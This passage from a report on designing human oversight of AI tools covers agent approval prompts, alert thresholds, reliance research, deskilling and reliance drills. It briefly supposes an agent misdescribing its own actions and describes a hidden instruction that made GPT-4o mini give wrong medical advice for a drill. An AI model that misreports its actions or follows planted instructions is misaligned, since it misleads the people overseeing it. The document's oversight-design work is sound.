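Prompts about single commands also make it hard to see what the agent is trying to do. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) contrasts them with prompts that ask users to review a multi-step plan. A command to delete a folder may look routine until the plan shows that the agent hasn't made a backup. But a plan can't replace every later prompt, because the agent may depart from it.

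According to *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's study of Claude Code in early 2026, use of automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% after about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something seems unusual.

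The figures don't establish that this is a sensible way to supervise an agent, though it may be. A higher interruption rate could mean that experienced users notice more problems, or that they give the agent harder tasks. People who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text, adds that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences. Interrupting also comes too late to prevent an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

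Anthropic has since made "auto mode", which lets the agent work for longer without interruption, the default on most of its plans. The company says that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and the users who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive. The increase in code changes also doesn't show that the agent takes fewer harmful actions.

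### Sorting actions by stakes

A team can reserve prompts for the actions that need them by sorting actions into tiers:

1. List every action the agent can take, including ones it rarely takes.
2. For each action, estimate the cost of a mistake, how long it would take to undo, and whether anyone would notice in time.
3. Compare the expected loss with the cost of a check, as in the rule for when checking pays.
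4. Let the agent act alone where a check costs more than it saves. Elsewhere, choose the lightest check that catches most errors.
5. Add up the time all the checks would take. If staff don't have that much time, reduce what the agent may do instead of hoping that they will read faster.

Suppose the insurance company from the earlier examples replaces its drafting assistant with an agent that can take 1,000 actions a day. The agent makes a mistake on 2% of them, a check catches 80% of mistakes, and staff time costs $36 an hour.

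| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | File a note, draft a reply | Send a reply, change a phone number | Cancel a policy, pay a large claim |
| Actions a day | 940 | 50 | 10 |
| Cost of a mistake | $2 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss without a check | $0.04 | $1 | $100 |
| Saved by a check | $0.03 | $0.80 | $80 |
| Cost of a check | $0.10 (10 seconds) | $0.30 (30 seconds) | $2.40 (4 minutes) |
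| What the company does | Lets the agent act and keeps an undo button | Has staff review each change in an hourly list | Has staff work out the answer before they see the agent's |

The checks take 65 minutes a day. Asking staff about all 1,000 actions, at ten seconds each, would take almost three hours and leave them far too little time for the large claims.

For a large claim, an employee reads the file and enters the amount the company owes. The agent pays only if its own figure matches, and a colleague decides if it doesn't. Answering first works better with an amount than with a yes-or-no question, because the employee and the agent will rarely reach the same wrong amount by chance. Both can still be wrong if they rely on the same false invoice, so for the largest claims the company should also confirm the invoice with whoever issued it.

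The prompt should state what will change and whether anyone can reverse it. Staff can check the facts in "Cancel this customer's home insurance today? She has an open claim, and the company can't restore the policy", but "Allow this action?" gives them nothing to check. The software should assign the tier from the action itself, not from the agent's description of it, since an agent that has misunderstood a task may describe the action wrongly.

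Small actions can also combine into a serious one. Changing a customer's bank details is easy to reverse until the agent sends a payment to the new account. The company could therefore move such a change to the top tier whenever a payment is due, and require approval once the day's small payments exceed a set total.

### Signs that the checks have failed

Users who approve without checking are easiest to spot in the logs when they approve faster than anyone could read the prompt. A 40-word prompt takes about ten seconds to read, so a user who usually approves in two isn't reading it. Slow approvals are weaker evidence of reading, because people may answer an email during a forced wait. Comparing approval times across prompts is more informative, because users who take as long over a routine change as over an unusual one probably aren't distinguishing between them. A fast approval can be legitimate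 if the user has just read the file, so the team should look at what she did beforehand.

Some products ask users to justify an approval in writing. If the same sentence appears under dozens of decisions, or most entries read "checked", users are writing only to fill in the box. Requiring more words would only give them more to copy. It is better to ask for a fact that differs from case to case and that users have to look up, such as the date of the last payment.

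Workarounds are more serious because they can remove the protection entirely. Users tired of clicking through Claude Code's permission prompts can turn them all off, using a setting Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. At the insurance company, staff might split a large claim into payments below the limit or have one person approve everything under a shared login. Disciplining them won't help if they don't have enough time to do the checks.

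The company should first remove the prompts that have never changed a decision and could not have prevented much harm. It can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent can't reach anything valuable, so that fewer actions need approval. According to Anthropic, this is safe but takes more maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. For high-stakes actions, the company should make the check impossible to switch off without a second person's agreement, and keep such checks few enough that people have little reason to switch them off.

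## Choosing when the AI should raise an alert

Some AI products monitor cases such as scans, payments or server logs, and alert users to the few that may need attention. The designer sets a threshold for how likely a problem has to be before the AI raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms, and a higher one does the opposite, so reducing both missed problems and false alarms requires a better model.

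### The textbook threshold

The threshold for raising an alert follows the same reasoning as the one for accepting a single output, and a team can estimate the costs in the same way. If p is the probability that a case is a problem, Cf the cost of a false alarm and Cm the cost of a miss, the AI should raise an alert when

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI to flag claims that may be fraudulent. Investigating an honest claim costs $20, and missing a fraudulent one costs $1,000 more than catching it. A miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, so the AI should flag claims whose probability of fraud is above 20/1,020, or about 2%. At exactly that probability, the company would investigate 50 honest claims for every fraud it caught. Those 50 investigations would cost $1,000, the same as missing the fraud.

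This rule is only correct if the AI's probabilities are accurate and users act on every alert. In practice, neither is guaranteed.

### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the problem is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the AI flags 90% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the honest ones alone (its specificity). It then flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are right, although it is right about 95% of all claims.

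People tend to overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a positive result. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. When asked for that figure, even physicians often give the test's sensitivity instead.

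A product can spare users the calculation by telling them how often its alerts are right. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had 60 people steer simulated drones while a fallible detector warned them of threats in the drones' photographs. Some participants learned how often the detector was right when it raised an alert and when it stayed silent, some learned its overall accuracy, and others learned how often it detected threats and how often it stayed silent when there were none. The last group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower than the other two. The insurance company should therefore tell investigators that about 15 in 100 alerts are right, rather than that the AI detects 90% of fraud. Overall accuracy would also mislead them, because an AI that never raised an alert would be correct on 99% of claims.

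### What happens when users ignore alerts

Investigators who find that most alerts are false may stop responding to some of them. The table compares the current threshold with a higher one, using invented response rates.

| Per 10,000 claims | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| True alerts | 90 | 75 |
| False alerts | 495 | 99 |
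| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 43% |
| Cost if users respond to every alert | $19,900 | $26,980 |
| Alerts users actually respond to | 50% | 90% |
| Frauds caught | 45 | 67 or 68 |
| Actual cost | $59,950 | $34,282 |

If investigators responded to every alert, the low threshold would be better, as the textbook rule implies. At these response rates, the high threshold catches 50% more frauds and costs much less. The low threshold would be cheaper only if investigators responded to more than about 82% of its alerts.

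This calculation assumes that investigators ignore true and false alerts equally often. If they can quickly recognize many false alerts as harmless, the low threshold may still be better. For example, if they acted on 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones, they would catch about 84 frauds at a cost of roughly $19,800, not counting the time spent glancing at each alert. A team therefore needs to measure how often investigators act on true alerts and on false ones separately.

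Limited staff time has a similar effect. If investigators can check only 174 of the 585 alerts and pick them at random, they will catch about 27 frauds. If they check the 174 claims that the AI rates most suspicious, those above the high threshold, they will catch 75. A company that can't investigate every alert should rank the alerts or raise the threshold, so that which alerts get skipped doesn't depend on who is busy.

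### Response to alerts and response to silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people use a warning system. They may act when it raises an alert, and they may assume all is well when it doesn't. The alarm literature calls the first "compliance" and the second "reliance". This report calls them "response to alerts" and "response to silence" because it uses "reliance" more broadly.

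Ideally, users would decide whether to act on an alert based on how often alerts are right, and whether to relax during silence based on how often silence is right. In the insurance example, silence at the low threshold is right for 9,405 of 9,415 claims, or 99.9%. An investigator could sensibly double-check every alert and never open an unflagged claim.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report published as an article the following year, tested whether people separate the two in this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these imperfect aids raised many false alarms but never missed a failure, while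 the other missed most failures but never raised a false alarm. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

False alarms hurt performance on the gauge task more than misses did. Participants whose aid gave false alarms agreed with 93% of its true alerts, but they took about four times as long to respond to them as participants with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also wrongly agreed with 35% of its false alerts. Participants whose aid missed failures kept watching the gauge and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

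False alarms also made participants rely less on the aid when it was silent. Participants with the false-alarm aid could have ignored the gauge during silence, since the aid never missed a failure. Yet before any alert or failure had occurred in a trial, their average tracking error was 243, while the groups with a perfect aid or no aid averaged between 98 and 131. The group whose aid missed failures averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lead people to conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

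### Are false alarms always worse?

Other experiments only partly agree. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes an experiment in which 60 students looked for a digit in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image. When only 75% of the red cues were right, participants gave no weight to the green ones, although 90% of those were right. Wrong green cues did not affect their response to red ones. Participants learned after every image whether they had been right, so the explanation can't simply be that they didn't notice misses.

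By contrast, Chancey and Handley (2016) found in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that false alarms weakened only people's response to alerts, while misses weakened only their response to silence. The 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft with a signalling system that was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. Trust in the system helped explain the effect of false alarms, but only in the group whose task the researchers had made risky. It didn't seem to explain the effect of misses.

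*Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, by Wiczorek and Meyer, describes a 2016 experiment with 72 students in which risk also mattered. Participants could give up two points to see an image again before deciding, and they lost ten points for a wrong decision. When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, participants using a system with many false alarms re-checked often, whether or not it had raised an alert. When they described the same task as sorting tissue samples, participants re-checked much less. People may be especially reluctant to trust the absence of an alert when they believe a miss could be fatal.

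A low alert threshold worked better for student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007). The pilots performed a task similar to flying while an alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, they were less responsive to it than when it gave equal numbers of each, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. The two settings were tested in separate experiments, the first with only twelve pilots, so differences between the participants may have contributed to these results.

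Users may tolerate false alarms if checking them is easy. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students operate a simulated drill and switch windows when a tone indicated that a cart was full. The students responded to about 97% of the tones, whether the system gave false alarms on 3% or 15% of the occasions when the cart wasn't full. Switching windows took a moment and could earn a large bonus. Most of the tones were also correct in every condition, so the result doesn't show how people would respond if 85% were false.

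Frequent false alarms probably make people slower or less willing to respond to alerts when checking takes effort. They may also make people distrust the AI when it raises no alert, but this is less certain. The experiments don't establish that misses are generally better than false alarms, because that also depends on the consequences of each error.

These experiments are also a poor guide to how people respond to silence in most real products. In the gauge and blurred-image experiments, half the trials contained a problem, and silence from the miss-prone gauge aid was right only 56% of the time. Fraud investigators would find a problem in about one in a thousand unflagged claims at the low threshold, so they would have little reason to keep looking and would probably never learn what the AI had missed. Participants in the experiments were also mostly students in short sessions with little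 at stake. But false alarms are common in real use. Wickens and Colcombe cite a 1999 report that well over half of alarms from some air traffic control systems may be false.

### How accurate does an alerting system need to be?

A common rule of thumb is that an aid may not be worth using if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Schuler and Yang give this figure in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, summarising a 2007 review in which Wickens and Dixon combined earlier experiments. Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at around 75% and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that limit even when they would do better to ignore it.

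This estimate is a reason not to add a poor aid to a task that people can do well themselves. In the gauge experiment, people with the false-alarm aid did worse than people with no aid. But the estimate isn't a useful standard when problems are rare, because overall accuracy then depends almost entirely on the cases without a problem. The fraud AI easily meets the standard with 95% accuracy, and an AI that never raised an alert would also meet it.

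Applying the 70% limit to alerts alone would also be a mistake. Only 15% of the fraud alerts are right, but each one leads to a $20 check that may prevent a $1,000 loss. A better test is whether the same people make fewer costly errors with the alerts than without them, after accounting for the time they spend on the alerts.

### When the training data contain too many problems

Developers often train an AI on data in which a rare problem is much more common than in real life, so that the AI has enough examples to learn from. If nobody corrects for the difference, the AI will overestimate how likely the problem is and raise too many alerts.

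Von Felten and colleagues studied how users respond to such an AI. In an online experiment, 46 people judged from lists of symptoms whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as extremely common and dengue as very rare in Europe. For each patient, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They judged 60 patients with an AI trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 with one trained mostly on dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each AI was right half the time.

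When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced AI but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the unbalanced AI and 58% with the balanced one. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the unbalanced AI's bias towards dengue and then rejected its advice even when it was right. Rejecting it may have been reasonable, since they had just read that dengue was very rare.

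Yet the unbalanced AI influenced them. Its advice roughly doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, and over time they also chose dengue more often before seeing any advice. With the balanced AI, they chose dengue and influenza less often as the session went on. The researchers conclude that a biased AI can reinforce people's neglect of base rates and a balanced one can reduce it. The evidence for this is mixed. At the start, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, but they didn't choose influenza less often, although the instructions implied that they should. The balanced set of cases also contained a fairly even mix of the three diseases, so following the stated base rates would not necessarily have led to more right answers.

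A team can correct the AI's probabilities without retraining it:

true odds = AI's odds × (odds of a problem in real use / odds of a problem in the training data)

Suppose half of the claims in the fraud AI's training data were fraudulent, compared with 1% in real use. A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which the formula reduces to 1 to 99, or a true probability of 1%. To raise alerts at the textbook threshold of about 2%, the company should flag claims that score above about 66%. If it applied the 2% threshold to the uncorrected scores, it would flag claims with a true probability as low as about 0.02%.

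The correction works only if the AI's scores were accurate for the mix of cases in its training data, and if fraudulent and honest claims each look much the same in use as they did in training. The company should therefore check the corrected probabilities against a sample of real claims.

### Graded alerts

A graded alert shows how likely a problem is, for instance by using "warning" for likely problems and "caution" for less likely ones. With graded alerts, a system can use a low threshold to catch more problems without giving every alert the same urgency.

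In the insurance example, the company could label the 174 claims above the high threshold as warnings and the other 411 alerts as cautions:

| | Warning | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 75 | 15 |
| Honest claims | 99 | 396 |
| Share that are right | 43% | 3.6% |

The cautions are still worth investigating, because investigating all of them would cost $7,920 in false alarms and save $15,000 in fraud. If investigators responded to 90% of the warnings and 20% of the cautions, they would catch about 70 frauds, slightly more than with the high threshold alone. But if the cautions annoyed them so much that they responded to fewer than 86% of the warnings, they would catch fewer than with that threshold alone.

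Experiments on graded alerts have produced mixed results. Du and colleagues report that people generally trust and follow alerts more when the stated likelihood is higher, which is the purpose of grading them. According to Wickens and Colcombe, a 1988 study found that graded alerts helped people monitor when their other task was difficult. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, however, three-level alerts sped up pilots' responses when the flying task was easy and slowed them down when it was hard. Overall, they found no benefit of three-level alerts over two-level ones.

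People don't always make good use of better information about likelihood. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on decision aids, compared several ways of expressing an aid's judgments, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. The aid improved people's performance, but in every format they fell far short of making the best use of it.

Graded alerts seem most useful when each level calls for a different action. A warning could stop a payment until someone investigates, while a caution could go on a list for end-of-day review by staff. If both interrupt the investigator and require the same investigation, the label only helps her decide which alerts to ignore. Two levels are probably enough for most products, since each extra level needs its own action and enough cases to check that its stated likelihood is right.

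### Preventing alert fatigue

Alert fatigue resembles the approval fatigue described earlier: people who receive many alerts stop paying attention to them.

People sometimes become more willing to follow alerts as they see more of them. Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 short trials with a threat detector whose alerts were right 70% of the time. The share of alerts that participants followed without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last, apparently because they had become familiar with the detector. The session was too short to show how people would respond to months of false alarms.

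Participants also differed widely from the average. By the last quarter, about 16 of the 41 followed more than 90% of the alerts without checking, while about 15 followed fewer than 10% without checking. The second group may have looked at the photographs before deciding, rather than ignoring the alerts. In a real product, a response rate of 50% could mean that everyone responds to half of the alerts, or that half of the staff respond to all of them and the rest to none. Raising the threshold might help in the first case. In the second, the team should find out why some people don't respond before it changes the threshold for everyone.

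The team should record whether users opened each alert, what they did next and whether the alert was right. If the alerts they ignore are mostly false, users may be using their time well, and the team can try to learn how they recognize false alerts and build that into the AI. If they ignore true and false alerts equally often, the team should raise the threshold or make checking faster, for example by showing both invoices in an alert about a possible duplicate. If users open nearly every alert but almost never act on a particular type, the AI may be reporting something they already know, and the team can probably remove that type.

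Improving the model is a better way to reduce false alarms than raising the threshold, because the company doesn't have to miss more problems. If the fraud AI's specificity rose from 95% to 99% and its sensitivity stayed at 90%, it would still flag 90 frauds but only 99 honest claims. Nearly half of its alerts would be right, and investigators would have 189 claims to check instead of 585.

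## Testing the measures and keeping trust calibrated over time

A measure that worked in a published experiment may fail in a product with different users, different errors and more time pressure. A team should test it on some of its own users before giving it to everyone. The team also has to keep measuring reliance after release, because reliance changes as people get used to the AI and as the AI itself changes.

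### Running a trial before full release

The team randomly assigns some users to work with the measure and others without it, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. If the team relied on volunteers, it would probably get the most careful people. When the measure is a display that affects one output at a time, such as a confidence label, the team can randomly assign it case by case. The team must test training on separate groups of people, because users apply what they have learned to every case. If colleagues are likely to share what they learn, the team should assign whole offices.

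The main outcomes are how often users accept right outputs, how often they accept wrong ones, and how long they take. Suppose the insurance company tests two measures for its drafting assistant, which is right on 916 of 1,000 questions. One group of staff sees a general warning, another sees the relevant passage from every policy the customer holds, and a third works as before. The results are invented.

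| Per 1,000 drafts | No measure | General warning | Policy passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts accepted | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Right drafts accepted | 870 (95%) | 779 (85%) | 879 (96%) |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 67 (80%) | 59 (70%) | 34 (40%) |
| Seconds per draft | 60 | 75 | 70 |

The warning lowered total acceptance by ten points, but only about eight of the 100 extra drafts that staff rejected were wrong. The passages lowered total acceptance by just two points, but they kept staff from accepting about 34 wrong drafts and led them to accept nine more right ones. At $36 an hour, the extra ten seconds per draft cost $100 per 1,000 drafts, so the passages are worth having if accepting a wrong draft costs more than about $3. If the company looked only at total acceptance, it would choose the warning because it lowered acceptance more. Total acceptance could also fall because the questions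 got harder or the assistant got worse.

The company needs about 290 wrong drafts in each group, or about 3,500 drafts in total including correct ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong drafts from 80% to 70%. That assumes decisions are independent. If each person handles six of the wrong drafts and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the company needs twice as many drafts. The reviewers who decide which drafts were right shouldn't know which group a draft came from.

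Before the trial starts, the company should write down what would make it stop the trial. One serious harm that the measure may have caused is enough for a pause, such as staff relying on an outdated passage and telling a customer that she was insured when she wasn't. For less serious errors, the company can compare the groups on fixed dates. If it tests for a difference every week for five weeks at the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a harmless measure. Testing at the 1% level each week would keep that chance below 5%, but the company may prefer the 5% level if stopping would do little harm and the errors are serious. The rule should also cover harm from rejecting correct drafts, such as customers waiting too long for an answer.

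Lee recommends tracking near misses, which are high-risk disagreements between user and AI that narrowly avoid a bad outcome. They usually happen more often than actual harm, so they can reveal a problem sooner.

The company should repeat its measurements about eight weeks later, and keep the comparison group working without any countermeasure until then. Suppose staff who see the passages now accept 65% of wrong drafts, up from 40%, while staff who don't see them still accept 80%. The passages now prevent about 13 accepted errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 34, so they are worth their cost only if each error costs more than about $8. Without the comparison group, the company couldn't tell whether the passages had lost some of their effect or whether everyone had become less careful.

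### Why users become less vigilant

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored its instruments for faults. Participants whose system had a constant level of reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Because the experiment compared constant with changing reliability, it only indirectly supports the claim researchers often cite it for, that long runs of correct output make people less vigilant.

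Another reason to expect vigilance to fall is that users notice fewer errors as an AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a user handles 50 outputs a day and notices one in five of the errors they contain. She will notice an error about every two days if the AI is right 95% of the time, but only about every ten days if it is right 99% of the time. With the more accurate AI, she has less evidence that it makes mistakes, and each check is less likely to find one, so it may be reasonable for her to check less.

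### When a better model does more harm

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable AI makes it more important to measure overreliance, because its errors are harder to detect in more convincing output. Suppose an update cuts an AI's errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000 outputs, and users become less careful and accept 95% of wrong outputs instead of 80%. The number of accepted errors falls from 40 to 9.5. Total harm still rises if the average remaining error costs more than a certain multiple of the old average:

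break-even multiple = (old errors × old acceptance) / (new errors × new acceptance) = (50 × 0.80) / (10 × 0.95) ≈ 4.2

For the contract assistant, an accepted error cost $2,000 on average, so 40 errors cost $80,000. After the update, the total would exceed $80,000 only if the average accepted error cost more than about $8,420. Even if the second reviewer missed every misread clause, the average would be $3,950 and the total about $37,500, so the update would probably reduce the harm.

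The result is different if the update fixes only minor errors. Suppose 5 of the original 50 errors are serious, each doing 100 times as much harm as each of the other 45, and the update eliminates 40 of the minor ones. The average error then does 4.6 times as much harm as before, and total harm rises by about 10%, although the AI makes 80% fewer mistakes. The company should still install the update, but it should have staff check the kinds of clauses where the serious errors occur.

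### When an update moves the errors

An update can also cause errors where users have learned not to expect them. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that because of this, a more accurate model can make the human-AI team less accurate.

The insurance staff learned to use the assistant's drafts for questions involving one policy and to write their own answers to questions involving two policies. Suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy on two-policy questions from 70% to 95% but lowers it on one-policy questions from 97% to 93%.

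| Right answers | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Staff who follow the old rule | 95.2% | 92.0% |
| Staff who follow the best rule | 95.2% | 93.4% |

After the update, staff do best by using every draft, since the assistant is now more accurate than they are on both kinds of question. But even staff who learn this rule give fewer right answers than they did with the old assistant, because they were strong where it was weak. The company should keep the old assistant for as long as its supplier allows, unless the new one saves enough time to make up for the lost accuracy.

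Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. If the old assistant got 916 questions right and the new one gets 870 of those right, the score is 95%. The new assistant has fixed 64 old errors and introduced 46 new ones, but overall accuracy shows only the net gain of 1.8 points. Developers can train an updated model to avoid new errors, but it loses some accuracy. A customer usually can't, but it can run both versions on the same test questions before switching, read the new errors and change its staff training if they have something in common.

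### Rebuilding trust after a visible failure

An obvious mistake by the AI can cause algorithm aversion, even on cases it handles well. If staff at the insurance company went from accepting 95% of correct drafts to accepting 75%, they would needlessly rewrite 183 more drafts in every 1,000. Lee suggests measuring whether users treat a failure as specific to one kind of case or change their view of the AI as a whole. Either response can be sensible, depending on the failure. Staff should keep treating other drafts as before after a mistake about two policies, but they should reconsider them all if they discover that the assistant has been reading last year's policies.

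Efforts to repair trust have had mixed results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises after a simulated robot co-worker made repeated mistakes, and none of them fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

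The company should tell staff which drafts the fault affected, whether it has fixed the fault, and how accurate the assistant was when reviewers retested it. It can then check whether staff have gone back to accepting correct drafts of the kinds the fault never affected. An apology would do harm if it persuaded staff to accept drafts again before anyone had fixed the fault.

### Does unaided skill fade?

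People who get used to an AI may do worse without it, which matters when the system is down or when they have to catch its mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish the loss of a narrow skill, such as mental arithmetic, from a broader loss of judgment. Losing skill at mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are very reliable, but language models are less reliable.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Colonoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. As Sánchez describes, the study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four centres did without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations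 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). AI exposure was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors.

The study wasn't a randomised trial of exposure to AI. Sánchez notes that the difference could come from the season, a change in the patients or a trend that had already begun. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the original researchers concluded only that continuous exposure "might reduce" unaided detection.

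Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
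| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the researchers found no loss of skill and no lasting learning.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors who switch between aided and unaided work every day have more reason to worry than those who stop using AI altogether.

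The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also had far more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss, and its mix of patients had changed. The doctors estimated the polyps' size themselves, so their counts are less reliable than a laboratory diagnosis of adenomas.

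Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". The evidence supports periodically testing people's unaided work, but isn't strong enough to justify withdrawing an AI that helps them.

### Reliance drills

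Hunter and colleagues proposed reliance drills in 2024. In a drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI's output and checks whether the user catches it, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their own employees. Since the organisation knows which outputs are wrong, it doesn't need reviewers to search a large sample for errors.

The planted mistake should be one that the user would have caught alone, because otherwise the drill tests knowledge rather than overreliance. Investigators can write the mistake themselves or have a language model do it. In an example from the paper, a hidden instruction made GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, give a wrong explanation for an unusual heart sound, although it typically answered the same question correctly without the instruction. An expert should check each model-written mistake before the drill, because it may be too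 obvious, too subtle or more dangerous than intended.

Hunter and colleagues don't discuss consent, although their drills involve deceiving people at work. A reasonable minimum is that staff agree to the programme in advance and know how the organisation will use their results, even if they don't know when a drill will happen. Whoever is responsible for the service should also approve it. Customers and patients haven't agreed to the drills, so no planted error should reach them. If the organisation can't guarantee that, it should run the drill on invented cases.

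For doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest drills that plant a mistake in about one email in a thousand. The software would block the doctor from sending that email, and doctors could suspend the drills when an urgent message came in. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. After a drill, investigators would check for harm and talk to the user about what happened. They would also watch for stress, excessive suspicion of the AI, and staff who switch to an unmonitored chatbot to avoid being tested. The organisation should delete the planted text from its records so that nobody later mistakes it for real advice.

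Hunter and colleagues would flag a user who misses a mistake as possibly overreliant. They recommend a simple warning first, then a course for people who keep missing mistakes. If many people miss them, the organisation should change the process or, in extreme cases, remove the AI.

A company can tell little about one person from a single missed error. Suppose 50 insurance staff handle 200,000 drafts a year, and one draft in a thousand is a drill containing a planted error. Each person gets about four drills a year. Someone who misses only one error in five has a 59% chance of missing at least one of the four, so if the company flagged everyone who missed one, it would flag most of its careful staff. Across the whole group, the 200 drills would measure the acceptance rate for planted errors to within about six percentage points. The company should therefore use the results to improve training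 and the product, not in performance reviews. It should also keep measuring how often staff accept correct drafts, which the drills don't test.

Nobody has shown that reliance drills work. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills and feedback, but they report no results. Evidence from related methods is mixed. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues described earlier, people who saw an aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. But in a 15-month study of phishing exercises with more than 14,000 employees, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) found that the training page people saw after clicking a fake link didn't make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them more vulnerable. An organisation that wants to try drills should give them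 to a random half of its staff first and compare how many real AI errors each half accepts.

### A monitoring plan

The plan below is for the insurance company after it has introduced the policy passages. The plan's intervals and limits are starting points, because no experiment has established the best ones.

| What to measure | How often | When to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong drafts | Audit of 1,000 drafts every quarter | It rises from 40% to 55% | Find the kinds of question involved and practise those |
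| Acceptance of right drafts | Same audit | It falls by 5 points | Practise questions where the draft is right and staff are often wrong |
| The assistant's accuracy on each kind of question | Same audit, and before every update | The best rule for using drafts changes | Delay the update, or rewrite the card and retrain staff |
| Time between opening and accepting a draft | Weekly | Most drafts get less time than it takes to read them | Check workload and targets before retraining anyone |
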